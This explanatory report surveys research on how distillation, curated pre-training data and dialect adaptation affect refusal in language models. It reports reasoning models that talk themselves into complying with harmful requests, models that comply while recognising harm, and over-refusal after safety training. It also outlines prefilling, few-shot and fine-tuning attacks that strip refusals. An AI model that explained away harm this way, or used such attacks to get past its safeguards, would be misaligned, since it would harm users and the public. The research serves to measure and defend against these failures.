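The best-known students trained on finished text come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. According to DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its training included a reward for safe answers, based on 106,000 labelled prompts. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples. Five started from base models, and the largest started from a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

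Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared that 70B student with its starting model on four English tests, with GPT-4o as judge. They report the share of safe answers, so higher is better:

| Test | Starting model (%) | Student (%) | Teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (laws and company policies) | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
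| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing over several turns | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student did worse than its starting model on all four tests. Its over-refusal didn't improve in exchange, since it fully answered 94.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, slightly fewer than the starting model's 96.8%. But R1 is a weak example of a safe teacher. OpenAI's o3-mini, which Zhou and colleagues ran on the same tests, scored between 70% and 95%.

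#### The same students in Chinese

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six students with CHiSafetyBench, which has multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content and open questions that a model should decline to answer. Its harm rate is the closest measure to an attack success rate (ASR).

The 70B student became safer, the reverse of the English result. It declined 55.08% of the open questions, up from 52.48% for its starting model, and its harm rate fell from 6.91% to 3.46%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese in pre-training, and that distillation improved its understanding of the questions. If they are right, a student adapted to a dialect might also refuse more once it understands what the user is asking. The refusal rate rose from 72.18% to 81.20% on questions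 that violate "values", a category that includes terrorism and ethnic hatred, but fell from 25.89% to 19.80% on discrimination.

For the other five students, the "before" models in Zhang and colleagues' "before and after distillation" comparison are the chat versions that Alibaba and Meta made, but DeepSeek started from the base models. The figures therefore compare two ways of turning a base model into an assistant, the original developer's training and training on R1's text.

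Compared with the official chat versions, R1's students did surprisingly well. Averaged over all six pairs, they declined 59.36% of the open questions, against 60.65% for the chat versions, and had a lower harm rate (3.13% against 5.58%). They gave responsible replies less often (50.65% against 55.58%). DeepSeek's 800,000 examples very probably taught the five students that began as base models to decline such questions. A base model can evidently learn to refuse from a teacher's text, at least if the text covers the right subjects.

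#### Why English tests look so much worse

English tests of the same family gave very different results. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested a range of open reasoning models, including R1's students, on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plainly harmful requests. A language model scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, with a threshold of 2 for a successful attack. The reasoning models' attack success rate was 60% to 95%, compared with under 5% for the baseline models.

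The subject matter probably explains part of the gap. CHiSafetyBench's open questions are about discrimination and "values", while StrongREJECT includes requests for practical help with crime. A Chinese company has good reason to prepare its model for the first kind. Zhou and colleagues found an example of this preparation when R1 answered a joke question about US visas for purple carrots with a statement about China's commitment to equality. The low threshold also makes Yong and Bach's figures higher than a stricter judge's would be.

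Their findings also suggest why training on reasoning might be especially risky. In 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, the model's written reasoning explained the harm away, for instance by assuming that a question about stealing card details came from a security professional. One model, s1.1-7B, did this after training on only 1,000 science problems and puzzles. Yong and Bach searched its training data for the phrases it used as excuses, such as "maybe the user", and didn't find them. Kakugo's training data also include the teacher's reasoning, so its students might pick up the same habit. However, models trained by reinforcement learning alone did this too, so a teacher isn't necessary for it.

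#### The repair

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights of the six students, and of R1 itself, on about 50,000 examples. Some covered safety subjects such as discrimination, and others were reasoning problems, which they added to protect the models' main skill. The six students' average refusal rate rose from 59.36% to 66.92%, and their harm rate fell from 3.13% to 1.55%. They also became better at recognising risky content than the official chat versions. (For all seven models together, the paper's introduction gives the gain in refusals as 18.39%, but this is a slip. The paper's own table has 60.54% and 68.93%, a difference of 8.39 points.)

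The repair reduced the students' abilities only slightly. No student lost more than 3.1 points on a standard set of maths problems, and coding scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. But the repair data covered some of the same subjects as the safety benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on new kinds of harm. The team also tested only Chinese safety questions and didn't measure over-refusal.

Yong and Bach got a large effect from far fewer examples. They added 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training of s1.1-7B, and the resulting model refused over 95% of the requests in their safety tests. It was built from a Qwen chat model that could already refuse, so the examples may only have had to preserve that ability. Fifty examples may not work as well in a student that began as a base model.

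### A medical student

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) put harmless medical questions from public datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers. They then gave harmful medical requests to the teacher, the student and the untuned LLaMA-3, and used Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, to judge the responses.

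| Unsafe answers (%) | 50 requests | 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 66 | 48.88 |
| LLaMA-3 8B before training | 46 | 47.66 |
| LLaMA-3 8B after training | 86 | 65.28 |

The student became much less safe on both sets. Training on more data seemed to reduce safety further, since a student trained on 5,000 answers scored 76% on the smaller set and one trained on 10,000 scored 86%, where a higher score is less safe.

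Jahan and Sun conclude that the teacher's skills passed to the student but its safety did not. The claim about safety is hard to judge, because a teacher that gives unsafe answers to half or more of the harmful requests has little safety to pass on. The claim about skills is also in some doubt, because by one measure of similarity the student's answers to ordinary medical questions were less like Meditron's than the untuned model's were (0.42 against 0.50, where higher means more alike).

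The safety scores are hard to reconcile. Jahan and Sun also counted how often each model gave a substantive answer to the 50 requests instead of declining. Meditron did so for seven (14%), but Llama Guard marked 33 of Meditron's replies as unsafe, so at least 26 replies were counted as both declining and unsafe. Either Llama Guard flagged harmless refusals, perhaps because the requests were alarming, or many of the apparent refusals contained something harmful. The student also got worse on this measure, going from 78% substantive answers to 94%, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact level.

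The interpretation of this change depends on the starting model. Jahan and Sun call it the "base" model, which could mean a model without chat tuning or just the baseline for comparison. It gave substantive answers to 78% of harmful requests, so it behaved more like a model without chat tuning than like Meta's chat version. If it had no chat tuning, the student may have had little ability to refuse before training, and may simply have learned to answer medical questions directly, including ones it should have declined.

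### Polite answers and refusals

An older study found more encouraging results about what students inherit. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data from ChatGPT. The data included about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online.

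The team then had the models continue sentence openings taken from the web, using the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Perspective API, an automatic rater, scored the continuations for toxicity. The imitation models' text was significantly less toxic than the base models'. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the students had inherited ChatGPT's safety guidelines and were learning to abstain as it does.

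This reading was reasonable in 2023, when few people had studied the question. But the experiment didn't test responses to harmful requests, and a toxicity score is a poor substitute for such a test. Perspective API rates wording, such as insults and threats. A polite guide to forging a passport would get a low toxicity score, and a refusal that repeats a user's insult might get a higher one.

Manner is also easier to learn than refusal, because a polite teacher is polite in almost every training example but refuses only when the prompt calls for it. Gudibande and colleagues found that after 20 million tokens of imitation data, the share of a LLaMA model's answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99%. But the 7B model's score on Natural Questions, a test of facts, dropped from 17 to 10 after training on the broad mixture. Training instead on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions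 of the same type raised the score from 17 to 22.

If refusal behaves like factual knowledge here, a student will learn it mainly from data that pair harmful requests with good responses. Even such data may not be enough. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students became less safe after training on a teacher's answers to harmful prompts.

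Later results show that a single model can improve on toxicity while getting worse at refusing other harmful requests. On AIR-Bench, Zhou and colleagues found that the 70B student of R1 was 11 points safer than its starting model in the category for hate and toxicity, but more than 20 points less safe in the categories for operational misuse and security risks. On a toxicity test alone, distillation would have appeared to make the model safer.

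A model that recognises a request as harmful may still comply with it. When Yong and Bach asked their reasoning models to classify the StrongREJECT requests as safe or unsafe, the models correctly classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe, but they complied with most of these requests when they received them directly. CHiSafetyBench's multiple-choice questions measure recognition, so they can't replace its open questions.

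### How close are these students to a dialect model?

Most of the students that researchers have tested on harmful requests began as chat models, including Konig and colleagues' students, Budathoki and colleagues' students, the 70B student of R1 and the three students in Tang and Yen's experiment with science questions. Kakugo also starts from a chat model, IBM's Granite, so these students are the better guide to it. Their results suggest that some loss of refusal is likely but that its size is hard to predict. In Tang and Yen's experiment, a Granite model kept its low ASR after training on a Qwen teacher's answers, but that training was in English, which Granite already handled well. Kakugo's students have to learn to write languages that Granite handles poorly, so their weights may have to change more.

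NileChat started from a base model, so most of these comparisons are less useful for judging it. Gudibande and colleagues' students also started from base models, but they were not tested with harmful requests. Jahan and Sun's student may have started from a base model too, but its teacher was unsafe to begin with.

The five smaller students of R1 are the closest match to a small model adapted to a new language or dialect. They started from base models and learned from finished text, and Zhang and colleagues tested them in Chinese. But Chinese is not a low-resource language, and four of the five started from Alibaba's Qwen models, which had already been trained on a great deal of it. NileChat learned mostly from translated English instructions. None of these experiments tests a base model, fine-tuned on translated instructions, with harmful prompts in the dialect it has learned.

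## Does clean pre-training data make a model safe?

El Mekki and colleagues also reassure readers that NileChat's training text came from curated sources with little toxic content. Several teams have measured how curation affects safety, mostly by training small English models from scratch. Their results vary a lot, partly because "curated" can mean three quite different things.

Fineweb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational quality. Other curators filter out harmful text, such as racist abuse or instructions for making a weapon. A few rewrite harmful text to teach a model how to treat a dangerous subject. The sources that El Mekki and colleagues name (educational pages, Wikipedia and news) are curated only for quality. An encyclopaedia article on nerve gas or a news report about a kidnapping is good text by that standard.

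### What selecting for quality does

Educational text tends to make a model less toxic. Microsoft reported in 2023 that phi-1.5, a small model trained on textbook-like text, was less toxic than comparable models trained on web pages. Sam, Goyal and colleagues observe in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) that educational filtering is associated with lower toxicity, but that some harmful examples get through the filter.

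Clean pre-training data doesn't reliably keep a base model from helping with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) turned harmful requests into unfinished passages for base models to complete. Their standard 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on Fineweb-Edu plus code, maths and synthetic text, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 44%.

### How Maini and colleagues built SafeLM

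Maini and colleagues wanted native safety, meaning safe behaviour that a model learns during pre-training and keeps through later fine-tuning. To achieve it, they changed the pre-training text for their model, SafeLM, in several steps.

They began by scoring web documents for risk, from 0 (harmless) to 5. They had a GPT-4 model score a sample, then used that sample to train a small classifier. They ran this classifier alongside a larger language model and kept the higher of the two scores, so a document counted as risky if either flagged it.

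Llama-3.1-8B rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The rewrites keep the facts in the corpus but add an explanation of the harm. For example, one original is a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, with image counts and an invitation to comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were and why they were wrong.

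The team turned documents scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. They called this set RefuseWeb. They then rewrote the dialogues as moral lessons in the style of ordinary web articles, so that the same principles also appeared outside conversations.

The last change was to scatter a special marker at random through harmful passages. SafeLM learned to associate the marker with harmful text. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses this association. As the model writes, SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to produce the marker next.

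As a base model, SafeLM had an attack success rate of 11%, against 44% for the standard model. The team fine-tuned both on the same instructions, including safety examples, and both rates fell to near zero. They then fine-tuned both on GSM8K, a set of harmless school maths problems. The standard model's rate rose to 38.8% and SafeLM's to 8.4%.

A developer who tested the two models before the maths training would have thought them equally safe. The effect of their different pre-training data appeared only after that training.

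### Filtering and rewriting compared

Maini and colleagues also trained models with only some of the changes. All of them went through safety fine-tuning and then the maths problems.

| Pre-training text | ASR after maths training (%) |
|---|---|
| Original mixture | 38.8 |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8 |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0 |
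| Plus harm markers | about 8 |

The original mixture already contained Fineweb-Edu, so selecting for quality gets a developer no further than the top row. Filtering out everything risky made matters slightly worse. A gap of five points could owe something to chance, or to the smaller range of text. But Sam and colleagues also found that training only on safe text produced the least safe base models. (The two teams overlap heavily, so this isn't an independent replication.)

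Adding the rewritten documents to the filtered corpus made the largest difference, lowering the attack success rate by 10.2 points. Adding the refusal dialogues lowered it by another 8.5 points. Maini and colleagues credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, but by their own figures that step lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than either of the others.

The markers can't simply go in later. When the team introduced them only during fine-tuning, the rate after maths training was about 30%.

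Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) retested SafeLM in *Beyond Safe Data*. Fine-tuning it on harmful examples raised the success rate of attacks to over 75%, and the rate stayed above 60% even with SafeBeam. SafeLM also scored only 13% on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise formatting instructions, against 27% for a standard model that the team had trained on Fineweb-Edu. They attributed the gap to severe over-refusal. Maini and colleagues had found no such drop on a different test. SafeLM's native safety seems to survive fine-tuning on maths but not a deliberate attack that fine-tunes it on harmful examples, and the model may be less helpful than its makers thought.

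### When the rewritten text should enter

A team adapting an existing model starts after pre-training has finished, so it matters when safety data is introduced. Sam and colleagues used the SafeLM material to train 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Some models were trained on rewritten documents and refusals from the start. Others were trained only on safe text until the rewritten documents and refusals were added, after 20% or 60% of training. A final group was trained only on safe text throughout.

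With ordinary decoding, the base models were safest when the safety material started 20% or 60% of the way through pre-training. After maths fine-tuning, starting at around 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant. Models with an earlier start also saw more safety material, which makes the effect of timing harder to isolate, but more material didn't consistently make a model safer.

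The later starts offer limited encouragement to anyone who wants to add good text to a finished model. Even the 60% start left 240 billion tokens of training to come, and those models had been trained only on safe text until then. A dialect model usually starts from a model already trained on the open web.

Good pre-training text may also need matching fine-tuning data. Li, Tang and colleagues inserted a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", about every hundred words in Fineweb-Edu, hoping the model would learn to check its own writing. They then tested it with a prefilling attack, which starts the model's reply with the first few words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.

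| Where the verdicts appeared | Unsafe answers under the prefilling attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.24 |
| Pre-training only | 65.45 |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.68 |
| Both | 7.47 |

Verdicts in the pre-training text had no effect on their own, but they helped when the fine-tuning data also contained verdicts. Fine-tuning alone produced most of the improvement.

This method also has trouble with open-weight models, because people who download one don't have to use the measures that produced the best results. Li, Tang and colleagues got their best results after further fine-tuning by mixing in some of their own safety examples and adding a cue to the chat template. Without these two measures, the attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning went from zero to 20.75%.

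### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Filtering has worked much better for a narrower purpose. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They compiled a list of technical terms and dropped documents that contained two or more of them, about 8% of the corpus. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the list would have dropped. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

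On a multiple-choice test of the relevant biology, where guessing would give 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.55% and the model with the milder filter scored 33.87%. The milder filter hardly reduced general knowledge (44.74% on MMLU, against 45.70% for the unfiltered model).

The effect of filtering also lasted through fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, and the models still resisted learning them after 10,000 steps. Other safeguards for open models have typically failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

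The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A chatbot that searches the web before answering would therefore lose much of the protection.

### Why filtering fails to teach refusal

O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast with SafeLM's filtered model by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge of how to alter a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them has little to reconstruct it from. A propensity, such as being rude or trying to do whatever the user asks, requires no particular facts and can develop from almost any text, so filtering does not obviously remove what a model needs to learn it.

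They tested this on two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, one of them pre-trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the other, and it was substantially more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, which fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

That fits the explanation, but the test is limited. It compares compliance in small chat models with biological knowledge in larger models that had no chat training, and the two groups had different filters. A cleaner experiment would filter one corpus for both purposes and measure compliance and knowledge in the same model. Many requests also fall between the two categories. Writing a threatening letter takes almost no special knowledge, making a nerve agent takes a great deal, and forging a passport is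 in the middle.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, up to a quarter of the corpus. The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan posts rose, but they also became better at recognising toxic text, and the team could steer them away from it more easily. With steering, toxicity fell at first as the share rose, then climbed again. A model may therefore need some abusive text in its training data to recognise abuse. However, the experiment measured toxicity rather than refusal, and the team doesn't recommend using 4chan posts for a quarter of the corpus.

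Li, Tang and colleagues looked for the opposite danger, that a model could work out harmful answers from safe text. They invented a world of drugs and their effects. Statements that a drug causes heart failure counted as safe, since a patient might need the warning. The only harmful text was answers that named a drug in response to a request for one that causes heart failure. They removed those answers from the pre-training data, trained small models to refuse such requests, and then attacked the models.

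The models gave the harmful answer in 30.60% of cases under a prefilling attack and 43.20% after harmless fine-tuning. They had learned from harmless examples how to work back from an effect to the drug that causes it, and they applied this to heart failure. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. Real medical text poses the same problem, because a corpus that teaches a model which medicines are dangerous together also teaches it which ones could be combined to poison someone.

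In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that removing knowledge can even make refusal easier to teach. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, they replaced medical words and phrases in Fineweb-Edu with a placeholder. After pre-training models on this text, they trained them to refuse medical questions and answer others. These models refused new medical questions twice as often as a model pre-trained on unfiltered text, without refusing many more of the other questions. When they instead removed whole documents, the model refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

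Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily distinguish subjects that were in its training data from subjects that weren't. This doesn't work for toxicity, because abusive sentences mostly consist of words that also appear in other training text. A model can refuse requests because the whole subject is unfamiliar, but developers still have to train it to do so.

### Some base models already refuse

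Contrary to the usual view, a base model can have some tendency to refuse harmful requests before safety training. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests of three base models on 100 harmful requests. On average, the base models refused 48% of these requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. The base models refused only 3% of harmless requests.

Two of the three models, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, came out after ChatGPT, so their training data could have included chatbot refusals copied from the web. The third, LLaMA 1, was trained only on text from before ChatGPT and still refused about half of the requests. But its refusals were short and blunt, and it often wrote that it didn't understand or couldn't help. People often write such things online, and a scoring method that checks for openings like "I cannot" counts them as refusals.

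A commenter on the post got a refusal rate of 13% from Pythia, a base model with well-documented training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that the OLMo base model rarely refused, but that it refused nearly all the selected harmful prompts after supervised fine-tuning. So refusal rates vary greatly between base models, and clean data isn't the obvious reason. Commenters pointed out that Alibaba included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in Qwen2's pre-training data.

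NileChat's starting model, Qwen-2.5-3B, comes from the next generation of that family. It may well have had some tendency to refuse harmful requests before El Mekki and colleagues adapted it. A developer could check by giving both models the same harmful prompts. Any such tendency in the starting model would have come from Alibaba's data, not from the clean dialect text.

### What clean dialect text can add

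Command R+ translated or wrote about 5 billion words of NileChat's corpus. Nobody seems to have tested how that much clean dialect text affects the safety of a model already pre-trained on the open web, so the answer has to come from the English experiments.

The most likely benefit is a less insulting tone. If the starting model was trained on little Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic, much of how it writes those dialects will come from lessons, stories and articles about local customs. It should pick up fewer insults than it would from social media. For the same reason, it may be worse at recognising dialect insults in users' messages, as Li, Chen and colleagues' results suggest.

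*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes an early attempt to clean up a finished model in this way, by training GPT-2 further on about 150,000 non-toxic documents. This experiment also measured toxicity rather than refusal.

Training on clean text is unlikely to remove dangerous knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien and colleagues had to filter the corpus before their models learned from it, and Rathi and Radford report that filtering only late in training works far worse. NileChat writes better Egyptian Arabic than Qwen-2.5-3B, the model it was adapted from, but if Qwen-2.5-3B could explain how to make a poison, NileChat probably still can.

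Clean text also doesn't show a model when to refuse, and developers who filter their data don't rely on filtering to teach this. Beam's developers, for example, removed sexual content and sensitive personal information before pre-training but still ran separate safety fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

El Mekki and colleagues' translation method could have transferred more safety than it did. RefuseWeb and the moral lessons are public, and a teacher could translate them into a dialect much as Command R+ translated Fineweb-Edu. It is unknown whether the translations would help this late in a model's training. Li, Tang and colleagues' experiment with verdicts suggests that the translations would do little unless the fine-tuning data also contained refusals.

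## Does adaptation erase safety that the starting model already had?

The answer depends first on the starting model. NileChat was adapted from a base model, while Kakugo's students were adapted from IBM's Granite, a chat model that can already refuse harmful requests, at least in English.

### Base model or chat model?

A base model refuses few requests, so adapting it can't remove many refusals. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) adapted Llama 2 13B to Traditional Chinese twice, once from the base model and once from Meta's chat version. Both went through continued pre-training on 3.1 billion tokens, then fine-tuning on about 80,000 prompts with answers written by GPT-4. The team tested both adapted models with 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven areas. The model adapted from the base version gave unsafe answers to 66% of the prompts about insults and 37.5% of those about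 crime, compared with 13% and 14.5% for the model adapted from the chat version.

Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025), in *DIPLomA*, found a larger gap in Basque. They took about 261,000 instructions with answers written by Llama 3 models, translated them into Basque, and mixed in some of the English originals. They used this mixture to fine-tune two models, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and the base version after continued pre-training on Basque. They gave each model 100 harmful requests. Native speakers judged the Basque answers, and GPT-4o judged the English ones.

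| Model | Safe answers in Basque (%) | Safe answers in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat version, not adapted | 7 | 94 |
| Chat version, fine-tuned | 23 | 90 |
| Base version, pre-trained on Basque and fine-tuned | 5 | 15 |

The model in the last row was built in much the same way as NileChat, including the fine-tuning on translated instructions. It is larger and comes from another company, but its results are still evidence against relying on a safe teacher. The Basque scores may exaggerate the problem, because the rating instructions also allowed a verdict of "unassessable", and some answers may have been too garbled to judge. Garbled answers don't explain the 15% in English, because the model could still write English.

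The chat version lost only four points in English. Its fine-tuning data came from its own model family, so the training may have changed it little, as happened when Konig and colleagues trained models on the models' own answers. Fine-tuning on other harmless data can reduce safety far more.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data alone could make it comply with harmful requests. In 2024 Qi, Panda and colleagues traced much of this weakness to the fact that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If a model opens with "Sure, here is" instead of a refusal such as "I cannot", it goes on to give the harmful answer almost as readily as a base model would, which is why prefilling attacks work.

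Harmless fine-tuning data consist almost entirely of answers that begin by doing what the user asked. Training on them makes such openings more likely for other prompts too, including harmful ones, and a refusal can disappear once a handful of token probabilities have shifted. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) adds that safety training after pre-training uses comparatively little data and often changes the weights only modestly, so later training for some other purpose can overwrite it. (Models with native safety hold up better.)

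Fine-tuning may make a model more compliant without removing its ability to recognise harmful requests. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable in the internal activations of Llama-3-8B after harmless fine-tuning, but the model's tendency to comply increased. This fits Yong and Bach's finding that reasoning models could label a request as unsafe and then answer it.

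Refusals may also be easy to lose because of their wording. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave the chat version of Llama-3-8B 1,000 harmful instructions, and half of its answers began with "I cannot provide information". With ordinary instructions, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of answers. The team then trained models to answer harmful prompts with a stock refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence. The models learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, which suggests that a model can learn a stock refusal as an automatic response, with little connection to what the user asked.

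If safety is lost mainly because refusals use stock phrasing, refusals that explain the particular harm should last longer. They did, but only slightly. A Mistral model trained on stock refusals gave harmful answers to 24% of test prompts, rising to 87% after further fine-tuning on harmless data. When the refusals instead gave explanations tailored to each request, the rate rose from 11% to 70%. Stock phrasing can't be the main reason for the loss, because the loss was nearly as large without it.

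### Fine-tuning a chat model in another language

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, ran the experiment that most resembles Kakugo's fine-tuning. They used Google's Gemini to write 1,000 harmless prompts and answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight languages. They fine-tuned six small chat models on one language at a time with LoRA, then tested each with SORRY-Bench in English and in the language it was fine-tuned on.

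The table gives the share of harmful requests, in percent, that the three smallest models complied with before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Fine-tuned in | English requests | Requests in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | – |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | – |
| | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
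| | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | – |
| | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Qwen3-0.6B appeared to become safer, but it also became worse at following harmless instructions, so the fine-tuning had probably just damaged it. Gemma-3-1B is more worrying because it complied with more than twice as many harmful English requests after a single pass over 1,000 harmless examples, while its handling of harmless requests changed little. The training settings were aggressive, and gentler ones reduced the damage without preventing it. Scores on a general knowledge test did not predict safety either, since they rose along with compliance in some models and fell in others.

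The 3- and 4-billion-parameter models changed less, but a test in only one language could still miss the change. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance with harmful requests in English generally fell after fine-tuning in other languages. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes how Upadhayay and Behzadan weakened the safety of chat models by fine-tuning them on harmless text in new languages, including invented ones.

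Given these results, Kakugo's fine-tuning probably changed how readily Granite refuses, but the direction of the change is unclear. Devine and colleagues used far more examples per language than Hawkins and colleagues did, and the effect seems to vary with model family, model size and language.

### Continued pre-training of a chat model

Continued pre-training usually involves far more text than fine-tuning, so it might do more damage. But very few teams have measured a chat model's safety before and after continued pre-training in a new language.

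In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and scored its output with ToxiGen, a test of hateful language. The share of toxic answers to English prompts barely changed, from 0.03% to 0.05%. For Chinese prompts it rose from 0.22% to 5.74%, still well below the base model's 24.8%.

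Part of that rise may come from the model switching from English to Chinese. In a separate test, the original chat model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, while after continued pre-training it answered 83.5% of them in Chinese. The original model's low toxicity on Chinese prompts therefore probably reflects how it behaved in English. ToxiGen's classifier was also built for English, so it may be unreliable on Chinese text.

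Li and Lee tried to preserve the chat model's original behavior by freezing some of its layers or components, or by training only a small add-on such as LoRA. None of these methods produced a model that learned to use Chinese while keeping that behavior. The versions that wrote more Chinese were generally more toxic. With LoRA at a low learning rate, toxicity was 0.79%, but the model answered only 29% of Chinese prompts in Chinese. At ten times that learning rate, it answered 91% in Chinese and toxicity reached 7.97%.

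Like other toxicity tests, this one provides little evidence about refusals. Li and Lee also used far less text than El Mekki and colleagues did for NileChat. Almost no published evidence shows how many of a chat model's refusals survive continued pre-training, so a team planning to do this would have to run the same harmful requests before and after to find out.

### Replaying safety examples

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while learning a new one. Researchers in continual learning have studied this problem for years, so the paper uses their remedies.

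The base version of Llama-2-7B first received safety training on 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless but harmful-looking. It was then fine-tuned on maths problems, film reviews or Python code. The next table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) on three English benchmarks after fine-tuning on maths or code, along with the maths score.

| Method | Uses stored safety examples | ASR after maths (%) | ASR after code (%) | Maths score (%) |
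|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 66.0 | 46.4 | 24.8 |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.0 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 22.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | No | 2.7 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| MagMax | No | 16.0 | 9.3 | 22.8 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) | No | 44.8 | 8.7 | 23.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the film reviews did much less harm, with an ASR of 6.2%. The answers in this dataset are only "positive" or "negative", so they may do little to train a model to do what users ask.

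DER, the method that Alssum and colleagues recommend, works by replay. Before fine-tuning, a developer stores a few harmful prompts with their refusals and the safe model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into token probabilities. During fine-tuning, the loss includes a penalty for drifting away from those scores:

L = L_new + λ · mean ‖f(x) − z‖²

L_new is the usual cross-entropy loss on the new data, f(x) is the current model's logits for a stored example, z is the stored logits, and λ sets how much weight the old behaviour gets. In effect, the model is distilled from its earlier self, but only on harmful prompts.

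A-GEM also stores examples, but uses them to correct any update that would increase the model's loss on those examples. LwF stores no examples and keeps the model's activations on the new data close to what they were before fine-tuning. EWC penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the safety data. It protected the model poorly during maths training and reduced the model's ability to learn code. For each weight, MagMax keeps the larger of the changes from safety training and fine-tuning.

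Replay needs very few stored examples. The team used 250 for the maths data, equal to 5% of the new examples. In a harder test, where a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, DER kept the ASR at 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50. But the DER model also refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% with LwF. LwF failed when a fifth of the data was harmful, with an ASR of 55.6%.

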